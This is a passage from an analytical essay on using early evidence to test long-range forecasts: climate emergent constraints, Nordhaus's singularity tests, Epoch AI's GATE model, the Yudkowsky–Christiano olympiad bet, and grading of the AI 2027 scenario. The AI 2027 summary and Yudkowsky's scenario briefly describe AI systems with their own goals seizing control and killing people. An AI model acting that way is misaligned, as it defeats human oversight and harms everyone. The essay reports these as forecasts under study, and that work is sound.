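Constraints can be related too. The four that passed the 2017 tests all implied a fairly high climate sensitivity. All four concern tropical low clouds, and three are significantly correlated with one another, so their agreement may not amount to four separate confirmations. If the models misrepresent those clouds in the same way, all four estimates could be wrong together.

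### From the models to the world

The regression treats the real climate as if it were one more model from the ensemble. Testing on new models cannot fully justify this, because every model might omit the same process. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?*, argue that the usual methods rely on strong statistical assumptions that are hard to defend and lead researchers to underreport uncertainty.

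We can add an allowance for this. Suppose that r is 0.9, so an exact observation would reduce the spread to 0.44 of its original size. If the real world may also lie off the models' line, with a further standard deviation half as large as the models' original spread in y, the remaining spread is

√(0.19 + 0.25) = 0.66

of the original. The size of the allowance is a judgement about what the models leave out, and the correlation among them can't supply it. A well-understood mechanism can help here because researchers can check parts of it outside the models. They can measure how bright snow is and how fast it melts, for example.

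Since the CMIP6 retests, some research has moved to narrower targets. Lutsko, Popp and colleagues, in *Emergent Constraints on Regional Cloud Feedbacks*, accept that earlier constraints from low clouds fail in the latest models and look instead for links to cloud feedbacks in particular regions. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) surveys constraints based on the seasons, including the one for snow, and recommends them as physically grounded tests because the same processes drive seasonal and long-term changes. That reasoning is sound for snow, but the constraint from summer and winter temperatures failed, so the reasoning has to be checked for each quantity.

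*A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (2026) tries to give the method a firmer mathematical basis by deriving some constraints from the theory of how a system responds to small disturbances. It still describes emergent constraints in general as empirical relations, informed by physics only in some cases.

Climate scientists also have not agreed on how to combine the models into a single forecast. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the IPCC's 2021 conclusion that no universal, robust method exists for weighting them, and discusses a way to choose policies without weights. For each policy and each model, one calculates how much worse the policy would turn out than the best available policy if that model were right. One then chooses the policy whose worst shortfall across all the models is smallest.

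## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists who forecast explosive growth have only one world economy to check their theories against, but they can work out what a theory implies for ordinary statistics and look for those signs. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, did this for the theory that computers will make economic growth accelerate without limit. For practical purposes, he dates such a singularity to the year when economic growth passes 20%. He circulated a draft in 2015, then revised the model and some of the tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), and concluded that the singularity isn't near.

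In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021) tentatively repeats this conclusion and offers the tests as early warning signs. He had the data when he chose the tests, but anyone can now rerun them on later figures.

### How growth could accelerate without limit

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus argues that this alone needn't change the economy much, because people still need food, and production takes labour, energy and materials as well as computing. In the long run, cheaper computing matters only if firms can use it in place of other inputs.

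The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily firms can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Suppose that this capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1, firms use about 10% more of it relative to labour, and its share of their costs stays the same. If the elasticity is 1.25, they use about 12.5% more, so its share rises. If the elasticity is below 1, its share falls.

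Nordhaus's main model has two inputs, labour and information capital. Let Y be output, K the amount of capital, A its quality, n the growth rate of labour, and α capital's share of income. In competitive markets,

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

People save a fixed share of output, s, and turn it into new capital, while old capital wears out at a rate δ. Quality improves at a constant rate, h. If the elasticity is above 1, α climbs towards 1 and labour drops out of the formula. Output is then proportional to A × K, and its growth rate becomes

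h − δ + s × (Y/K)

Each unit of capital produces more every year, so Y/K grows at rate h. Saving the same share of output therefore increases the capital stock by a larger percentage each year, and growth keeps accelerating. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output stays finite at every date, unlike population in the doomsday equation. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the 2015 draft, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

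In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10% a year, labour is constant and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

With an elasticity below 1, growth in output per person eventually stops because the supply of labour limits output. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates such a limit with hammers: a third hammer adds less than the first two as long as people have only two hands.

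Nordhaus also considers whether consumers could speed up growth by spending a larger share of their money on goods that become cheaper quickly. Using American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, he finds that they spend a slightly smaller share on those goods, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if they spent a larger share, this wouldn't produce a singularity, since growth could rise only as far as the rate in the fastest-growing sector.

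### The tests and their results

The growth formula explains most of the predictions. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises because firms' spending shifts towards it. Output growth is a weighted average of capital's fast growth and labour's slow growth, so productivity growth rises as capital's weight increases. Effective capital, A × K, grows faster than output because labour's slow growth holds back output but not capital. If information capital can replace other kinds of capital, its share of the capital stock rises too.

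These are the six tests in the 2017 version, all on American data:

| Prediction | Data | Result | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Earlier studies and the business sector, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: estimates lie on both sides of 1 | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Productivity of labour and capital combined, 1890–2014 | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | – |
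| Capital's share of income rises | National income and business income, 1948–2015 | Passed: up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Around 2100 |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960, adjusted for quality | Failed: the ratio fell slowly | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Private assets since 1960 | Passed: intellectual property grew most | More than 100 years |
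| Productivity speeds up outside information technology, because official figures understate how fast computers improve | Industries, 1987–2014 | Failed: no general acceleration | – |

The same two tests passed in the 2015 draft, but the tests that failed included those of wages and the price of capital. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists both failures: wage growth was slowing when it should have sped up, and the price of capital other than computers was falling only slowly.

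The elasticity matters most to the theory, but the data are least clear about it. Nordhaus cites published estimates from 0.7 to about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if he assumes technology has favoured neither input, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias. For information capital, the elasticity was above 1 over the whole period from 1929 to 2015, but for information-processing equipment it fell to about 0.7 after 2000.

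Nordhaus extrapolates the two trends that pass his tests to estimate how far off the singularity is. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. That share was about 40% in 2015, so if it rose 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in 2100. He gives a range of 20 years either way, depending on the period he fits. But since 1990 the share has risen about 0.2 points a year, and at that rate it would take about 200 years.

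### Other explanations for the two passes

Several rival theories also predict a rising capital share. One is that firms have gained market power. Nordhaus counts all income other than workers' pay as capital income, so if firms face less competition and raise their prices, the extra profit raises the measured share even if technology stays the same. His test uses the income share as a substitute for α, but the two are equal only in competitive markets.

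Housing and mistakes in separating business owners' pay from their profits may explain some of the rise. Nordhaus mentions both problems and says his estimate of the increase is probably an upper bound. His figures also include depreciation. Software loses value faster than buildings, so a shift towards software raises capital's measured share even if owners end up with no more.

Cheaper equipment is an explanation that is harder to distinguish from Nordhaus's theory, because both begin the same way. If machines become cheaper and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is slightly above 1, firms replace some workers and capital's share of income rises. But the process may stop if machines stop getting cheaper, or if the remaining jobs are harder to automate. The rising share supports the claim that firms could substitute capital for labour in those years, but gives much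 weaker support to the claim that they can keep doing so until capital earns 80% of income.

Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, dispute the result itself. They hold that the shares of income going to labour and to properly measured capital have both fallen over recent decades, while a growing share has gone to a third input, which they call genius and which digital technology can't copy. If they are right, the capital-share test fails, and genius could limit growth as labour does in the model with low elasticity.

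The history of the capital share also makes passing this test weaker evidence. According to Trammell and Patel, the share in developed countries has moved up and down between 20% and 40%. A series that regularly rises and falls will often be rising when someone checks it. A share well above 40% would be much stronger evidence, because the usual explanations for its past swings don't predict a share that high.

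The growing share of information capital has rival explanations too. Most of the growth came from intellectual property, which includes research and entertainment as well as software. If companies spend more on research because new ideas are getting harder to find, the share rises and the test is passed, even though the growing difficulty of finding ideas points to slower growth. Countries that move factories abroad and keep design at home also end up with a larger share of information capital.

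The test results are more informative together than either pass is alone. Capital's share rose, which passes one test, but productivity growth stayed low, which fails another. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without making production much cheaper, so capital's share rises but productivity barely does. Their theory predicts this combination, whereas Nordhaus's model requires both capital's share and productivity growth to rise.

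### When should the failed signs have appeared?

A failed test counts heavily against the theory only if the sign should already be visible. We can check this for productivity growth by assuming an elasticity of 1.25 and effective capital that grows 15% a year faster than labour. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share, α/(1 − α), then grows by 15% × (1.25 − 1)/1.25 = 3% a year.

If this applied to all capital and its share started at 30%, the share would reach about 37% after ten years. Growth in output per worker would rise from 4.5% to 5.5% a year. Nothing like that happened between 1970 and 2014, so this version of the model is inconsistent with the data.

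If only information capital improves this quickly, and it starts with 5% of income, the share reaches just 6.6% after ten years. That adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth, which ordinary changes in productivity could easily hide. The theory still requires growth to speed up from the start, but the effect stays very small for decades. (At the same pace, information capital would need about a century to earn half of all income, so this defence of the theory also makes the singularity distant.)

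The test of the capital-output ratio is weaker than it looks, for a different reason. Output growth is an average of growth in effective capital and growth in labour, so whenever effective capital grows faster than labour, it also grows faster than output. This is true whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.8 or 1.25. The failure of the test is therefore evidence that capital as a whole wasn't improving quickly, but we can infer little from it about substitution. The test also depends on statisticians measuring quality well. If capital isn't adjusted for quality, it falls relative to output in the model once growth takes off, because each unit produces so much more.

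Wages are no better as a test. They rise in Nordhaus's simulation because capital never replaces labour completely. But he also considers a version in which unskilled workers and machines are perfect substitutes. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of machines, so slow wage growth can't refute both versions.

The test for hidden productivity growth checks the statistics rather than the theory. If official figures understated how fast computers improve, industries that use computers, such as airlines and steelmakers, would seem to get more output from the same inputs, and their measured productivity growth would speed up. It didn't, which makes the failure of the productivity test more believable. Consumers' use of computers could still hide some growth, but Nordhaus calculates that even a large error there would add only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year.

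The elasticity need not be above 1 yet. Estimates from 1948 to 2014 measure how well that period's machines replaced its workers, and Nordhaus sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. In his example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. If most jobs keep one task that only people can do, the gains from automation may be modest for years and then enormous once that last task is automated.

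So the failed tests lower the probability of a singularity mainly if it would come gradually. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.1 to a singularity before 2050, 0.2 to a later one and 0.7 to none at all. Suppose also that the probability of seeing no faster productivity growth up to 2014 is 0.3 if the singularity comes early and 0.8 otherwise. The test then lowers the probability of an early singularity from 0.10 to 0.04 and raises that of a later one slightly, to 0.21. But if automation has little effect until nearly every task is automated, the 0.3 should also be about 0.8, and the test changes nothing. The disagreement over the tests is largely about what the probability for the early case should be.

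One contributor to the forum discussion thinks the results count against an early singularity, because productivity isn't speeding up and the trends in capital fit only a timescale of 100 years or more. On such economic arguments alone, he would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably below 50%, but would still give a meaningful chance to one coming soon. He also doubts that a singularity requires information capital to dominate, as it does in Nordhaus's model. If AI could run factories and build robots, people could expand ordinary machinery without more workers. Growth might then take off while information capital was still a small share of the total, and the test of that share would not detect it.

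The tests also cover only one route to explosive growth. If AI speeds up AI research, h rises, and trends from a period when h was roughly constant can't show when that rise will start. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and concludes that economic considerations give no good reason to rule it out this century.

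### Applying the tests to the AI boom

Spending on data centres raises information capital's share of investment whether or not the data centres pay off, so passing that test during a construction boom is weak evidence. A rise in capital's share of income is also weak evidence if it comes from the profits of a few chip and software companies, because market power could explain those profits.

Faster productivity growth would be better evidence, but American productivity growth rose in the late 1990s, as businesses installed computers, and then slowed again. A few years of faster growth would fit a temporary boom as well as the start of an acceleration. If productivity growth kept rising for a decade, including in industries that buy AI but don't make it, while capital's share of income rose above its historical range, few of the rival explanations would fit.

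Even then, the claim that capital's share of income approaches 100% would need a separate argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht asks whether supply and demand for capital can produce a world in which labour earns nothing, rather than assuming that world from the start. Nordhaus addresses demand through the elasticity, but for supply he assumes that people keep saving the same share of their income.

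### GATE: investment now, explosive growth later

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a newer growth model that makes predictions for both the next few years and the long run. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI. GATE has three connected parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research produces *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
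2. Effective compute automates work. Training larger models lets AI do more kinds of task, and running more copies increases the amount of work it does on each.
3. Automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more AI.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how automation will turn out. Building capacity quickly costs extra, which slows investment.

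GATE's headline results include trillion-dollar investments in infrastructure and yearly growth of around 30%. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast episode about the model, reports that the default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. The usual rate is about 3%. Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs show what would follow from a given set of assumptions, and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts.

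The predictions depend on different assumptions:

| Prediction | Assumptions it depends on most |
|---|---|
| Very high investment in AI now | Investors foresee the payoff; they receive most of the benefits; building quickly isn't too expensive |
| Steady automation of work | More effective compute lets AI do more tasks; the list of tasks stays fixed |
| Explosive growth later | AI workers can multiply through investment; no scarce input or unautomated task holds output back |

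The link between compute and automation matters for all three predictions, so the success of one can support another. How strongly it does so depends on why the prediction came true. Real investors don't know how automation will turn out, and they may spend heavily because they have good evidence or because they are too optimistic. Suppose the claim about compute and automation has a probability of 0.5, and heavy investment has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Observing heavy investment then raises the claim's probability to 0.57. If explosive growth also requires that there be no bottlenecks, which has an independent probability of 0.4, the probability of explosive growth rises only from 0.20 to 0.23.

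Low investment would also be hard to interpret. Epoch built two optional additions to the model, one for uncertainty about automation and one for research benefits that go to people other than the investor. Both can reduce investment today, so low investment could mean that investors are cautious rather than that AI can't automate work.

The long-run result comes mostly from the idea that people can build AI workers much faster than the human labour force grows. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI explains that this produces explosive growth in a range of standard models. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub lists what limits this growth in GATE: tasks that depend on one another, the cost of adjusting quickly, and physical limits. Investment figures from the next few years provide little evidence of how strict those limits will be when AI can do most work. Epoch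 AI also expects GATE to predict poorly near and beyond full automation, where growth would be fastest.

Epoch was surprised by how quickly explosive growth appeared in the GATE model and by how robust the result was. That robustness makes near-term data less informative about the result. If world growth in 2027 is nowhere near 23%, the default settings are wrong, but a user can assume that full automation needs more compute and get the same explosive growth later. Early data can therefore help us choose among GATE's settings and dates, but they are a much weaker test of the assumption about AI workers that nearly all the settings share.

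## The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet on the mathematics olympiad

If a growth model's early figures are little evidence about takeoff, we can look instead for an early event that supporters of rival theories disagree about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, tried this in 2021. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt takeoff, while Christiano expected fast but continuous change that would show up in the economy first. After many hours of debate, they had one bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. Two AI systems did so in July 2025, and Yudkowsky had given this a higher probability than Christiano had.

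### Two theories of takeoff

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought AI would change the world gradually over decades or centuries, as farming and industry had. Christiano expects much faster change, but he thinks that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using it. At some point AI will double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. This acceleration would affect the economy along the way, so Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

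Yudkowsky thinks that small improvements in an AI's design can have enormous effects once they cross a threshold. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans, but they don't have a tenth of our impact on the world. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to stop weaker AI from changing the economy much. In his main scenario, the economy grows by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

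The two theories therefore make sharply different predictions about the last few years before takeoff. Their predictions about earlier years are much closer, since under both, AI could get steadily more useful while the economy grows at an ordinary pace.

### Why they struggled to find a bet

Yudkowsky said he and Christiano had trouble finding a bet mainly because both would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. His story looks like business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's looks like smooth growth until that growth ends the world. Yudkowsky also said that his confident predictions concern AI well above human level. He compared the earlier period to a rocket's turbulent climb through the atmosphere, and said he could find few events that he considered more than 75% likely and that weren't already obvious.

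Christiano thought they probably did disagree about the near future. He believed that extending trends gave better forecasts than Yudkowsky's approach, and he blamed the lack of bets on Yudkowsky, who had not given probabilities for measurable quantities. It also annoyed him that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people with Christiano's views, since that implied Yudkowsky's own view had predicted something different.

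Both explanations could be correct. A theory that is confident only about the final stage gives its supporters little reason to put numbers on earlier stages. But if the theories agree about ordinary progress, neither side can claim it as a success, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's theory than under his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect those before takeoff either. He was willing to bet on fast growth, and offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%. But it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then it would be hard to collect.

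### The terms of the bet

The olympiad came up because Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was far too low and said at least 16%. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published the terms in February 2022:

- Christiano gave a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky one above 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits.
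- Christiano gave a probability below 4% that an AI could solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6, with a rule for choosing problem 3 instead in some years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.
- A silver or bronze medal would not count for either side.

Christiano later treated his own probability as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. A gold medal would then favour Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, that would favour Christiano by a ratio of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit.

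Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning does. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and suggest that he had been too confident about the future in general. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, his views would shift in the same direction, but by less.

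Moving from 30% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Since he gave an AI gold medal an 8% chance overall, this implies that he put the chance at about 13% if takeoff would be hard and 6% if it wouldn't.

Yudkowsky made a more modest claim about the bet. He said that doubling Metaculus's figure would be a little progress towards a good forecasting record, even if Christiano turned out to agree with him.

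### The gold medals

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum score for gold. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reproduces the company's statement that three former IMO medallists graded its model's proofs independently and agreed on every score. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the students, with no tools or internet access.

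The IMO's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and the president of the IMO confirmed the score. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that small changes in the conditions can turn a student who would miss a bronze medal into one who reliably wins gold. For example, a team leader might submit only the best of several attempts, or withdraw quietly if none is good enough. Tao therefore declined to comment on any result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed in advance.

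Christiano had already decided how to handle such doubts. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, he said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but would not let a company make a hundred attempts and report whichever won gold. He also confirmed that only the 2025 olympiad could still settle the bet.

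The market stood at around 40% before OpenAI's announcement and then jumped to 93%. It resolved in Yudkowsky's favour with Christiano's confirmation, according to a reader's comment under Christiano's post. Another reader wrote that they had by then lost track of which theories had led to the disagreement.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome less than clear-cut because neither model solved problem 6. That was the hardest problem under Christiano's rule, and he had been more confident that AI would not solve it than that AI would miss gold. By his own terms, his probability of a hard takeoff should have risen, but not to 50%.

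### Working out the update

Suppose that someone thought the two men's theories equally likely before the result. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the gold medals raise the probability of Yudkowsky's theory from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose also that an abrupt takeoff has a probability of 0.7 on his theory and 0.2 on Christiano's. Its probability was 0.45 before the result, and afterwards it is

2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.53

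If no AI had won gold, the probability of an abrupt takeoff would have fallen only from 0.45 to 0.44, because both men had expected that outcome.

One bet can't settle much at this rate. Yudkowsky would have to win five independent bets of this kind in a row to raise the probability of his theory from 50% to 95%. Even then, the probability of an abrupt takeoff would be below 70%, since his theory doesn't guarantee one. Christiano wrote that a larger set of bets would have been better. He had first suggested that if Yudkowsky won, people should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky's opinions relative to Christiano's, but he withdrew this as a recommendation after a reader objected that neither man had studied the question for long.

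### What the two probabilities measured

The 16% and 8% are two people's forecasts, but the calculation treats them as the probabilities of a gold medal under two theories of takeoff. Both people also had opinions about mathematics, how soon powerful AI would arrive and how hard the olympiad is, which could have affected their forecasts. Yudkowsky's figure was just twice the Metaculus forecast, and he didn't derive it from his theory.

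Christiano's figure changed for reasons that had nothing to do with takeoff. On Manifold he explained that he had begun with a probability below 4% and raised it to 8% in the same week, after looking at old problems and the scores needed for gold. He put his first answer down to a common tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are. (He had competed at the IMO in 2008.) For a looser version of the bet, which allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year, he would have said 10%. If we compare each of these figures with Yudkowsky's 16%, the result changes noticeably:

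| Christiano's probability of gold | Likelihood ratio | Yudkowsky's theory after gold | Abrupt takeoff after gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 8% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

A few hours with old exam papers therefore made nearly as much difference to the answer as the bet itself did.

The bigger problem is that each man's views form a bundled theory. Yudkowsky could be right about mathematics and wrong about takeoff, but the calculation assumes that whoever is right about one is right about the other. To drop this assumption, we can give each man an even chance of being right on each subject. The gold medals raise the probability that Yudkowsky was right about AI and mathematics to 2/3. What they do for his theory of takeoff depends on how strongly the two subjects are linked:

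| How often the same man is right on both subjects | Yudkowsky right about takeoff, after gold | Abrupt takeoff after gold |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 60% of the time | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time (no link) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Christiano's original post contains good reasons to think the link is weak. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so they would learn little from the result about how intelligence works. AI mathematics had hardly any trend to extrapolate, so the bet wouldn't test trend extrapolation either. His claim that progress is smooth applies to crowded fields with heavy investment, and few people had invested in theorem proving.

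These reasons are hard to reconcile with Christiano's plan to raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which would require a gold medal to be more than twice as likely if takeoff will be hard than if it will be smooth. The plan is easier to defend on the grounds that someone who misjudges a question he has thought about should be less sure of his other views. Christiano would then have reason to be less sure that takeoff will be smooth, but no particular reason to adopt Yudkowsky's theory.

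Other people gave an AI gold medal a high probability without sharing Yudkowsky's reasons. One reader took his side of the bet and thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. Another, who had recently served on the jury of a harder contest, argued that a program could collect many points mechanically. For example, algebra software might solve most geometry problems. In a year like 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

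This suggests a third theory, on which AI progress is faster than Christiano expected but still smooth. In an invented example, this theory starts with a probability of 0.2 and the two men's theories with 0.4 each. On the third theory, the probability of a gold medal is 0.4 and that of an abrupt takeoff is only 0.2, which is also the takeoff probability on Christiano's theory. The gold medals still favour Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1, but they favour the third theory over both, and the probability of an abrupt takeoff falls slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38. As with the wandering magnetic pole, the evidence can give the most support to a theory that neither side had bet on.

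### Did AI reach gold gradually or abruptly?

How AI reached gold-medal level is also evidence, and may bear on takeoff more directly than the medal does. Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, with 28 points. That attempt used two specialised systems, and Willison, a programmer who follows AI closely, notes that people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The systems then took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 a single language model read the problems as originally written and finished within the contest's time limit. The score rose by one problem, but the method improved much more.

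The difficulty of the problems also makes the result look like gradual progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. In 2025 these ranged from 5 for the easiest problem to 50 for the hardest.

| System | Date | Hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind, specialised) | IMO 2024 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | May 2025, on an American olympiad problem | 30 |
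| Gemini 2.5 Pro, already public | IMO 2025, best of four attempts | 25 |
| The two gold-medal models | IMO 2025 | 25 |

In 2025, five of the six problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or less, which had happened only one other time since 2000. None of the five was harder than problems AI had already solved, while problem 6 was much harder. An AI could therefore win a gold medal that year without any new ability. Epoch AI sees the real advance as reliability, because each model had one submission and wrote five proofs without logical gaps.

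A calculation in *TheBayesian's Shortform* supports the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes people and then how often AI completes it. OpenAI's o3 model, released about three months before the olympiad, could do 80% of tasks that take people 20 minutes. Adding six months for the delay between building a model and releasing it makes nine months, enough for that task length to double about three times, to 160 minutes. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. But the calculation came after the result, and two doublings would give only 80 minutes, which isn't enough.

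Some evidence also suggests that the progress was abrupt. When language models attempted the American olympiad in March 2025, none did well at first. OpenAI said that its gold-medal model used new, general techniques, and that the result surprised many of its researchers. Alex Wei, who led the work, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he thought a gold medal in 2025 was really unlikely.

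But surprise is a poor measure of abruptness, because even smooth progress will surprise people who misjudge its speed. According to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast for an AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, long before any AI came near a medal. Christiano wrote on Manifold that progress in AI mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which describes a fast trend rather than a sudden jump.

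On balance the route looks more gradual than abrupt. This favours Christiano only slightly, because Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that even the fastest takeoff would have earlier systems that people could point to afterwards as forerunners. If a gradual route had a probability of 0.8 under Christiano's theory and 0.6 under Yudkowsky's, observing one would lower the probability of Yudkowsky's theory from 0.67 to 0.60 and that of an abrupt takeoff from 0.53 to 0.50. Even if we accept the simple calculation, this would remove more than a third of what the bet had added.

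The 2021 debate also contained a disagreement that followed more directly from the theories. Christiano expected investment in AI and computer hardware to reach trillions of dollars a year before takeoff, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said his model came close to ruling this out, but he hoped to find something earlier to bet on. Investment would be a better test than an olympiad medal, because each man's answer came from his account of how AI changes the economy. But heavy investment has other possible causes, as the GATE example showed, and it wouldn't prove that takeoff will be smooth. Forecasting researchers have since searched more systematically for near-term questions that divide people with different long-term views.

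## AI 2027: grading the early predictions of a takeoff scenario

Yudkowsky and Christiano found only one early event to bet on. *AI 2027* offers many more, because its story begins in mid-2025 and gives dates and figures. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025 and has since graded it twice. The group estimates that AI progress has run at 65% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo sees this as a reason to expect the rest of the scenario, including the takeoff, to unfold at a similar speed.

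### The steps of the scenario

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, summarises its plot in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Until the end of 2026, AI systems mostly get better at coding and start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating all the coding at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and China steals a copy of its model. During 2027 the AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. About a year after automating coding, OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending the company keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of their own take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down for a few months and makes its AI safer.

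Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to get the main points right but knew that many details would be wrong. For example, he recalls thinking the goals they chose for the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They all thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for takeoff.

The story has four main steps, which rest on different evidence:

1. Computing power and benchmark scores keep growing. This extends existing trends.
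2. AI automates coding. The forecast extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can do, known as its *time horizon*.
3. R&D uplift rises. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, and the scenario puts it at 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 at the end of that year.
4. Takeoff follows. For each stage, the forecast estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided by the uplift.

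In Lifland's rough example of the last calculation, people alone would need three years to get from an AI that is superhuman at coding to one that is superhuman at all AI research. The first AI makes research five times as fast, so the stage takes 0.6 years. The uplift figures came from surveys and rough calculations, and the estimates of how long people would take without AI were rougher still. Nobody can check either against a takeoff that hasn't happened, so data from 2025 and 2026 mainly test the predictions about computing power, benchmarks and coding, and only the beginning of the predicted rise in uplift.

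### The February 2026 grades

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their first assessment of the scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), through the AI Futures Project. They estimated the pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65.

That figure depends on how Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Across all fifteen, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. They preferred this method because their main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. It is also better for judging the theory, because seven predictions about one trend aren't seven independent tests,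 and sceptics about takeoff also expected more data centres.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
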